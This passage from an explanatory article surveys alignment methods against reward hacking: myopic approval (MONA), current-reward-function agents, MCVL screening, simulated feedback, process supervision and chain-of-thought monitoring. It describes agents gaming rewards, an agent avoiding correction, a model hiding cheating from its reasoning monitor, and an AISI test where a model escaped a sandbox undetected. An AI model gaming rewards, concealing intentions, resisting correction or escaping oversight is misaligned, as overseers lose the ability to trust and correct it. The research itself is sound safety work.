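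The later work on MONA adopts much of Ngo's position. It rules out semi-myopia by requiring approval that doesn't depend on results. It also accepts that the agent will not learn strategies the overseer can't appreciate, however good they are. The blog post on *MONA* credits Ngo with the worry, which the theorem does not address, that an agent might have its own goals and choose one action that commits it to pursuing them later. The training doesn't reward this but might still produce an agent that does it.

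Shah has also relaxed the rule a little. When asked how MONA would train an agent to use a computer, he recommended showing the overseer the screen immediately after each action. The overseer could then catch simple errors, such as clicking on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table. This means the score also reflects the consequences of one step, which he considers safe in that setting.

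### When an agent adds up approval

Ngo's conversion works because it subtracts the approval available in the next state. If designers skip the subtraction and train an agent to maximize total approval over time, the same expected benefit counts again at every step.

For example, the manager might give a score of 1 for placing an order, which completes the task, and 0.3 for asking for another quote, which does little harm. A myopic assistant with enough quotes places the order, but one that maximises its total approval keeps asking for more, since four more requests earn 1.2 and it never has to stop.

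Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. In their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment overall, even when the agent played badly. An agent can then earn more total reward by repeating any loop of actions that brings a little praise each time than by finishing the task.

Knox and Stone tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They built 19 models of human reward from the feedback of 19 trainers, and had an agent maximise each one at different discount factors. The agent failed to reach the top with all 19 models at a discount factor of 1, and with 18 of them at 0.99. With every model, it collected more predicted reward at 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failures, and the car was moving in a loop each time.

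Those trainers had taught a myopic agent, so they may have adapted their feedback to it. In a second experiment, 42 people each taught an agent to cross a small maze, with the discount factor fixed from the start. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one loop that earned more praise than blame.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a much smaller confusion can be enough. A state's reward is how good it is in itself, and its value also includes what it leads to. They say that a score *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

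(1 − β) · reward + β · value

for some β above 0 and up to 1. An approval score for progress is a natural example, since it praises a state for what should come next.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as the stages of a supply contract. An ordinary day is worth 0, and a day of negotiation is worth -1. Signing the contract is worth a large amount, say 100, but an average of 98 ordinary days then pass before the next negotiation can begin. An assistant that negotiates for one day and signs earns 99 every 100 days on average, or 0.99 a day.

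Now suppose the score gives a day of negotiation 5 instead of −1, because negotiating leads to a contract.

| Behaviour | Score per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate for a day, then sign | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Negotiate forever | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises this score over the long run never signs, which is the worst possible behaviour in this example. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, if the final reward is large enough and the wait afterwards is long enough. A myopic agent would compare only the scores for signing and for negotiating another day, so it would sign as long as the overseer scored signing higher.

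Reward and value can be conflated without anyone making an obvious mistake. Many systems learn a reward function from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people choose the piece with more reward in it. If they also consider where each piece leads, the learned reward also reflects what happens afterwards. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward can equal the value function, apart from a constant.

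This has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function rewarded being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A therapist rewarded for signs of progress might keep arranging one-minute successes, because a cured patient would stop coming.

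In theory, scoring each action by its *advantage* avoids the problem. The advantage is the action's value minus the value of the best action available, so the best action scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. A long-sighted agent then gains nothing by lingering and still prefers the right actions. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly with learned scores that only approximated the advantage.

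Long horizons can also work with human feedback if the task has no end. Knox and Stone (2014) found that removing the end point from simple tasks reduced the problem with generous trainers, and sometimes eliminated it, so people could successfully teach long-sighted agents. An agent that reaches the goal can then keep earning praise, so it has less reason to avoid finishing. The supply contract has no end point either, but the long wait after each signing is enough to make endless negotiation more rewarding than signing.

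## Judging simulated behaviour and simulated consequences

A far-sighted overseer has to predict what an action will lead to, and a computer model of the world can help. It can show the overseer behaviour that nobody has carried out, or simulate the likely consequences of a proposal. Scores based on a simulation count as hypothetical judgements because an action's real effects can't change them. However, the action's simulated effects can still change the scores, which is enough for some reward hacks to work.

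### Labelling imagined behaviour

An ordinary agent can learn that a cliff is dangerous only by driving off it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) propose having the agent simulate the fall and asking a person about it. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), has three stages.

1. A neural network learns from recorded experience how the environment responds to actions. It can then produce *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions, that never happened.
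2. A search program looks for imagined trajectories that would be informative to label. A person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict these labels. This stage repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
3. The agent acts by imagining possible futures and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

The search in stage 2 looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

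J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability the world model assigns to the trajectory, λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be, and J measures how useful a label would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. One favours trajectories unlike any already labelled, and another favours those whose predicted rewards differ across several copies of the reward model. A third favours low predicted rewards, so that the person sees enough unsafe states. The last favours high predicted rewards, which helps expose reward hacks. If the reward model overrates some strange behaviour, the person sees that behaviour and corrects the label before any agent has tried it.

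In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Agents trained with queries about only real trajectories rarely encountered the trap during training, and they failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST could generate queries about any position. Its reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

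This success depended on allowing unrealistic trajectories, but in a car-racing game, strictly realistic ones worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find unrealistic images hard to interpret. They simulated their users, taking labels from the true reward function. They also trained the world model on random exploration, which can itself be dangerous.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people both to explore and to give feedback. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena while trying to stay safe, which provided the data for the world model. Labelling the imagined videos took another ten hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. Contractors gave high scores for being near an apple, so an agent could have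 done best by standing next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating the apple.

In an arena without walls, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of ReQueST's falls were the contractors' mistakes. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. But it then ate all three apples, while ReQueST's agent ate two on average.

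Another arena contained REALab's movable blocks, which carried the ordinary agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples, while ReQueST's agent did the task. But ReQueST's agent got its rewards from the reward model, not the blocks, and the contractors were told to give negative scores to behaviour near the blocks. The result therefore shows that people can teach an agent to avoid a form of tampering they already know about. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find forms that people can't recognise.

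ReQueST also works best when visible signs precede the danger. Removing every recorded fall from the training data made little difference to the agent's safety, perhaps because the contractors also gave negative scores when the agent was close to the edge. There is no such sign before a robot drops a porcelain cup onto a stone floor.

### Scoring the future by today's standard

ReQueST's reward model is finished before the agent starts work. If people keep updating the standard while an agent is working, the agent might gain by influencing those updates. *Current-reward-function optimisation* is meant to remove this gain. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

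Let Sₜ be the state at a future time t, and Θₜ the reward function in force at that time. A standard agent choosing at time k tries to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every imagined future with the reward function in force when it chooses.

Suppose the purchasing assistant again has six choices in a day, and altering the survey adds 10 to every score from then on.

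| Plan | Score under whichever survey is then in force | Score under the survey in force at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Six sound orders | 6 | 6 |
| One alteration, then five sound orders | 65 | 5 |

With the alteration, the assistant now loses one sound order and gains nothing. To plan this way, the agent must be able to apply the reward function to imagined states, whereas an ordinary agent only receives rewards for real ones.

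Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tried this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid world where the agent was supposed to collect diamonds. It could also push a word that changed the rules to reward rocks, which were more plentiful. The standard agent changed the rules and collected rocks, while the current-reward-function agent left the rules alone and collected diamonds, even though this earned it less reward.

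An agent that judges the future by its current reward function may resist having that function corrected. In another version of the grid world, the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can lack the incentive to avoid correction if it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function. Such an agent doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

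The argument assumes that the reward function has no other effect on the world. If other people or systems could read the function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The method also doesn't protect the information that the reward function receives. If the assistant can falsify delivery reports, today's standard will give a high score to an imagined future full of false reports.

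### Screening each training example

Many agents don't plan by simulating future outcomes, but training can still reinforce accidental tampering. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) address this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* by deciding which experiences the agent should learn from.

The MCVL method runs a check when a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted. It makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It then runs both copies and scores their behaviour using the original agent's current reward model for the first n steps and its current value estimate for the state and action reached after that. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

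Suppose the purchasing assistant alters the survey by accident and receives a reward of 10, although its reward model predicted 0. The copy that learns from this experience will start altering the survey. Under the current estimates, an alteration is still worth 0 and a sound order is worth 1, so this copy scores lower than the copy that does not learn from it, and MCVL discards the experience.

The copies need enough training for their behaviour to diverge. Comparing them after a single step was unreliable because an agent changes its behaviour only after its value estimates have started to favour the new behaviour, and those same estimates are meant to detect the problem.

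Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, including an arm that could earn a large bonus from a hidden button. Ordinary agents learned to exploit such flaws in the reward. MCVL agents did about as well as those trained on the true reward, although training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The paper also proves that if the agent's estimates of both policies' returns are within ε of the truth, accepting an experience lowers the forecast policy's true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The bound applies to each experience separately, so small losses could still add up.

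The estimates have to be reasonably good at the start, so MCVL needs some initial data without hacking. With no such data, it did no better than the ordinary agent. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in versions with the hack removed, but designers of a real system may not know what to remove. Much of the protection seems to come from this clean data. Agents that kept their initial reward model, with no screening, matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. They did badly where the initial model contained errors, which is where screening helped most.

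Most of these experiments ran the forecasts in the actual environment, not in a learned model of it. The simulation's accuracy mattered in one grid world, where the agent had to water tomatoes but could make them all look watered by stepping on a bucket. MCVL prevented this hack only when its simulation tracked the tomatoes' true condition. If the simulation had included the illusion, stepping on the bucket would have met the agent's current standard.

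### Six sources of approval

An overseer can also use simulations to set the score itself. This is tempting when the agent is myopic, because the overseer has to supply all the foresight. *MONA* lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies them to the purchasing assistant's request for quotes.

| Basis for approval | How the manager scores the request | Main drawback |
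|---|---|---|
| Prediction, assuming the overseer finishes the task | Considers whether the quotes would help the manager place a good order | Rewards only plans that the manager could carry out |
| Prediction, assuming the agent finishes the task | Considers how useful the quotes would be to the assistant | Rewards only plans whose merits the manager can see |
| Prediction by somebody more capable | Asks a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and not mention it |
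| Simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | Chooses a supplier in a simulation and scores the result | The request may nudge the manager into completing a hack |
| Simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Lets the assistant choose a supplier in the simulation | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| The real outcome | Waits to see how the real order turns out | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

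The DeepMind team expects the second option to be right in many cases, and it used this kind of approval in its main experiments. The later options let an agent learn strategies the overseer would never have thought of, including bad ones.

Better predictions aren't necessarily safer. In the loan environment, where the agent hid applicants' nationality in its summaries, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden information and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without learning why it was valuable.

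The team tested a version of the fourth option on the loan task. They had a frozen model make a loan decision from each summary, then based the summary's approval on the result of that decision instead of on reading the summary. Training was still myopic.

The hack still came back. The agent again slanted its summaries positively or negatively depending on nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the slant. When the team changed the nationality on the applications, the decisions changed too. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but not its incentive to cooperate with the frozen model. A slanted summary could now raise its own score, so the simulation had effectively turned a two-step hack into a single-step one. Methods that score a reasoning step by how often it leads to a correct final answer raise the same concern.

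So far, the order of the six options rests mostly on argument. Heath began to test it in the grid world with the blocked camera, replacing perfect approval with scores learned from examples of intended and hacked behaviour. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely achieves anything has few opportunities to hack, so this result is little evidence about safety. Heath leaves the options that involve simulation to future work.

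### Showing raters what happens next

Other evidence favours simulated consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of foresight feedback, that an action can distort the rater's prediction of its results. For example, if a chatbot falsely tells a shopper who wants 8K resolution that one of the televisions has it, the shopper may rate the conversation highly and discover the truth only after buying.

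The experiments used simulated shoppers, restaurant customers and students choosing courses. The chatbot could see the features of three options, and the user had to ask about them. In the ordinary version, the user rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the user first made a choice, a language model simulated the outcome, and the user gave a rating after seeing it. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the users and the outcomes, and each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

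The researchers also calculated the true utility of each choice. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable option was available for $1,200 scored 0.8.

The first two rows below show the shopping results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with simulated users. The other rows come from a study in which 200 people used versions of Llama-3-8B.

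| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users' rating, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated users' true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People's rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People's regret rate | 64% | 23% |

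At the end of the conversation, people liked both chatbots about equally. Ordinary training uses ratings collected at this point, so it would have barely favoured the honest one.

The method relies on keeping the simulated outcome independent of the chatbot's claims, for example by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A false claim can then affect which television the user buys but not the resolution the simulated television has. The simulator also doesn't need to be especially good. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12.

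Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings a rater's comparisons closer to those of someone who sees the whole future. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the rater sees N steps ahead, the unseen steps can shift a comparison by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, that is about 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty. The bound does not cover simulation errors. Such errors probably mattered little in these tasks, because a product's fixed features determined whether it met the request, but Liang and colleagues expect more complicated situations to need more elaborate simulations.

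### Why simulation helped shoppers but not loan applicants

The DeepMind team attributes the difference to the type of hack. The false claim about the television is a single-step hack that misleads the rater, and a simulated outcome exposes it. The slanted summary is the first half of a multi-step hack, which someone in the simulation can then complete. For future systems more capable than people, the team would keep foresight feedback and use other methods, such as giving raters better assistance, to catch single-step hacks.

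The quality of the outcome measure matters too. In the shopping task, the outcome was whether the product met the user's request, which the chatbot couldn't change. In the loan task, the labels for correct decisions matched nationality perfectly, so rewarding the simulated decision rewarded bias. If the labels had been unrelated to nationality, the agent would have gained nothing by hiding nationality in the summary.

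Suppose the purchasing assistant can propose three orders, and the manager can either predict an order's value from its text or simulate next month's staff survey.

| Proposed order | True value | Manager's prediction | Simulated survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound order | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor order with a misleading description | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Overpriced order that includes gifts for the staff | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

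Training on the manager's predictions favours the misleading description, while training on the simulated survey favours the gifts. Using the lower of the two scores would favour the sound order in this example, but neither team tested this combination, and it would still fail for an order that both misled the manager and pleased the staff.

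## Process supervision, or judging steps instead of results

Using a simulated survey to judge an order still means judging it by its results, even though the results are imaginary. *Process supervision* means giving feedback on the individual steps of a piece of work, while *outcome supervision* means giving it on the final result. In AI safety, "process supervision" usually describes a way to avoid rewarding a system for what its actions do in the world. In machine learning, it means marking every line of a solution as well as the answer, which doesn't by itself prevent such rewards.

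### Thinking in a box

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organisation that builds AI tools for research, set out the safety case for process supervision by placing AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, designers adjust every component according to how well the whole system performs. At the other, people understand each component's role and judge the component by how well it fills that role. Ought's main example was the scientific literature review, whose conclusion is hard to check against an outcome, so readers trust it only if the method was sound.

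In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) discussed a version that drew on conversations with Christiano and others. Byrnes misunderstood it at first, but after a long exchange with Karnofsky he reconstructed it roughly as follows.

1. The system thinks for a limited time without contact with people or the internet, though it may read a stored copy of the web.
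2. It proposes a step that would affect the world, such as sending an email.
3. In a small share of cases, the designers pause the system, and an auditor judges how sensible the proposal looks without carrying it out.
4. Training uses this judgement to adjust only what the system did since its previous proposal.
5. In the other cases, the step goes ahead, and its consequences play no part in training.

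Byrnes now treats process supervision in Karnofsky's sense as the same idea as MONA. It doesn't require anyone to read the system's thoughts, so the system could brainstorm for five hours in a way nobody can follow and still be under process supervision. This had confused Byrnes, who objected that each printed step is itself the outcome of a process nobody sees. Ought's version goes further and tries to keep the unseen part small by dividing work into pieces people can understand.

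The arrangement is meant to keep training from reinforcing misconduct that nobody notices. Suppose the purchasing assistant gains a little improper influence over a supplier, nobody notices, and its orders turn out better. Ordinary training would reinforce this, and the assistant could gradually become bolder. Under Karnofsky's version, the better orders would not be rewarded, because training uses only evaluations of the assistant's proposals. Byrnes agrees that this solves that problem. As with MONA, though, the system can still learn to make proposals look better than they are.

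Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about what else such a system would learn, though so far both have supported their views only with arguments. Byrnes expects a system that has to look ahead to predict the verdict, as Ngo described, to also develop preferences about the future, which training won't remove as long as they help it pass audits. The system might later act on these preferences in a situation unlike any in training. Karnofsky considers this possible but noticeably less likely than problems caused by training that rewards unintended outcomes.

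### Marking the working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K dataset, a set of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. The model wrote its solutions one step per line.

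The team measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one such case, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but one of its steps was that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

Some models learned by imitating human-written solutions. Others started from five worked examples, then trained on whichever of their own solutions reached the right answer. The team also built two reward models to choose the best of 96 attempts at each problem. The *outcome reward model* learned to predict whether an attempt would end in the right answer. The *process reward model* learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

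| Training | Method of choosing among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
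| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the same reward model also provided the scores for reinforcement learning.

Feedback on answers alone produced right answers almost as often as imitation and required much less labeling, only a number for each problem instead of a full solution. But it left more faulty reasoning in the solutions. These error rates are rough because people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a step and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

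Although the outcome reward model had learned only from final answers, its verdicts matched the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than the final-answer labels (77%). The team suspects that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step rarely helps in reaching the right answer. By contrast, manipulating users may well help an assistant earn high satisfaction ratings.

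In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder, competition-style problems. People checked each step of many model-written solutions, producing a dataset of roughly 800,000 labels called PRM800K. A verifier trained on these labels picked the best of many attempts at new problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome labels at about 8%, and estimates that matching it with a larger model would have taken about eight times as much training computation. The harder problems and the much larger set of labels may explain why step labels improved final answers here when they had made little difference in 2022.

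### What step labels leave out

Karnofsky's version protects against tampering by combining judgement before execution with myopic training. A system can use step labels without meeting either condition.

| | The step gets credit for its own score only | The step also gets credit for later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the step before it has effects | Karnofsky's version, and MONA | Step scores added up over a whole task |
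| The score depends on how things turn out | Step labels calculated from final answers | Ordinary outcome training |

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes a three-step recommendation, and the manager scores each step after reading it. The first step summarises the suppliers' offers. If the summary leaves out one supplier's record of late deliveries, it is less complete, but the later steps recommending that supplier look more convincing.

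| First step | Its own score | Scores of the next two steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Summary without the late deliveries | 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 2.5 |

Training on the total favours the omission, even though a person has read and scored every step. This is a multi-step reward hack, and a careful reader who sees only one step at a time could easily miss it. Training on each step's score would favour the full summary.

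The version of the 2022 experiment that trained with the process reward model avoided this problem by treating each step as a separate task. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and the program kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. Uesato and colleagues also argued that process feedback removes the reward for tampering, and described decoupled approval as an especially pure form of process feedback. Their experiment couldn't test the claim about tampering because a word problem contains nothing to tamper with.

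The other condition fails when the labels come from outcomes. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers calculate labels instead. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how Math-Shepherd, a well-known 2024 method, does this. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a verifier to predict these shares directly.

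In *MONA*'s programming task, for example, if five of eight continuations passed after thorough tests and all eight passed after easy ones, the thorough tests would be labeled 0.625 and the easy ones 1. Training would then favor the easy tests even if it credited each step only with its own label. The loan agents' hack returned for the same reason when a frozen model's decision determined the approval.

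Some methods score the change in the chance of success instead. *AutoPSV* (2024), for instance, looks for the first step after which a verifier's confidence falls sharply. If p₀ is the chance of success before the first step and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances after each later step, the scores over T steps add up to

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀

The intermediate terms cancel, so if the chance of a right answer starts at 0.5, every solution that ends in a right answer has a total of 0.5 and every solution that ends in a wrong one has a total of −0.5. An agent that maximises the total therefore maximises the outcome, although it gets its feedback earlier.

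Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. The advantage function of any policy, which measures how much better an action is than that policy's average, can replace the original reward without changing which behaviour is best, but the raw chance of success can't. In a case they construct, an agent trained to maximise the sum of these chances makes the same mistake as one that adds up approval, and loses at least a third of the maximum possible return.

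### Why answers became the main signal

Ought had worried that outcome training would displace process supervision. A designer can start with a system whose parts all have clear roles, but training the whole system on a chosen measure can almost always improve its score, and the parts then gradually lose those roles. Ought pointed out that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

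Reasoning models write out a long passage of working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Their developers now train them mainly by checking the final answer. DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, is a prominent example. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so developers can produce huge numbers of training examples without paying anyone to read the working. The model is also free to find methods that a human marker wouldn't have thought of.

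Process reward models also have weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports findings that they often fail on problems harder than those in the standard collections, and do worse than general language models asked to criticise each step. Because they are learned, they can also be fooled. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit regular errors in the scoring without reasoning any better. A program that compares the answer with a known solution is harder to exploit, though the cases of hardcoded answers and rewritten test files show that it can still be exploited.

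Process reward models therefore work mostly alongside outcome checks, helping to choose among attempts, guide a search or locate an error. Some now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses such a model to check systems that look things up as they reason, judging both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a laboratory protocol and, separately, the protocol as a whole.

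Tampering matters most for agents that act in the world, and their labels again tend to come from outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the correctness of a single action, unlike that of a line of algebra, is often unclear, so developers estimate it from what eventually happens. A process reward model built this way for office assistants could learn to give high marks for altering the survey.

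### How much can a total reveal?

Jia and colleagues prove that step labels can make learning easier by a smaller margin than engineers long assumed. A single final score doesn't show which step deserves the credit, but enough different totals can reveal what the steps are worth. Similarly, if three restaurant bills show that soup and bread cost 7, bread and tea cost 5, and soup and tea cost 6, then soup must cost 4, bread 3 and tea 2, although no bill lists the individual prices.

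In the theorem, each record contains H steps and one number, the sum of the steps' true rewards. A program looks for the reward function whose sums best fit n such records. For any policy π, the return predicted by this function then differs from the true return by at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

|𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, defined as the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often this happens in the records. Quadrupling the number of records halves the error, and a task with twice as many steps needs about eight times as many records for the same accuracy.

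The result requires that the records already exist, that one of the candidate reward functions is correct, and that the records cover what the new policy does. The last condition is hard to meet for language models. Suppose the records come from tossing a coin between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always picks the same option. If the state is just the step number, C is 2. If the state includes everything written so far, as it does for a language model choosing one word at a time, only about one record in a million contains the full sequence, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps gives no advantage over coverage of whole sequences in this case.

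Learning from totals alone can be much harder for an agent that collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this efficiently under certain conditions, but also constructs a two-step task where efficient learning from totals is impossible. The reward in that task depends on d features, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d if the agent sees only totals. If the agent sees a reward for each step, the number grows roughly with d².

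For oversight, it matters more that the theorem compares two ways of learning to maximise the same total. With both kinds of data, an early step gets credit for helping later ones. The theorem also assumes that the recorded total is the true one, but tampering would make the two differ. It is therefore a good reason to doubt that capable models need step labels, but it doesn't bear on whether Karnofsky's version would make them safer.

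### Reasoning that nobody can read

An overseer can grade only the steps that a model writes down, and grading them changes what the model writes. If a model loses points whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning the plan. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw the second result in 2025, when a coding model trained under such a penalty kept cheating but left its intentions out of its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

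This advice conflicts with process supervision of the reasoning. A developer who scores the chain of thought gets more control over what it contains but can trust it less as evidence of what the model is doing. Training only on the answer avoids putting direct pressure on the reasoning, which is one safety argument for outcome supervision, but it doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is complete.

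For a time, the design of language models gave some assurance that part of their reasoning would be visible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, argued that a standard model can do only a limited number of thinking steps before it produces the next piece of text, so it has to write some steps down to solve a problem that needs a long series of them.

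That limit has loosened. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its thinking internally. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows, as can training on text written by other models. The OpenAI team expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

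The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in December 2026, reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

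These changes weaken Ought's version, which needs readable steps, more than Karnofsky's, which never relied on reading the system's thoughts. But his auditor has to judge a proposal on its own, and the more a system can work out unseen, the better it may get at writing proposals that pass. An AISI test gives some idea of the difficulty. Models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An auditor who can pause the system and study one proposal for hours should do better than this monitor, but would have to recognise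 a harmful action before seeing what it does.

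## Debate and assisted judgement

An overseer who scores proposals can't wait for the results, so each score can only be as good as the overseer's understanding of the proposal. That understanding can fall short even when the overseer is cleverer than the agent. Suppose the purchasing assistant has read 3,000 pages of supplier contracts and proposes an order with a firm that it knows is about to close. The manager sees a sensible order at a good price and approves it. The agent knows something about its own action that the overseer doesn't, which Christiano calls the *informed oversight* problem. In one of his examples, an agent that has plagiarised a story may know which book it copied, while an overseer might have to search every book in existence to find out.

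Amplification and debate are both meant to solve this by giving the overseer help from AI systems as capable as the agent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes and compares the two methods.

### Splitting a question into parts

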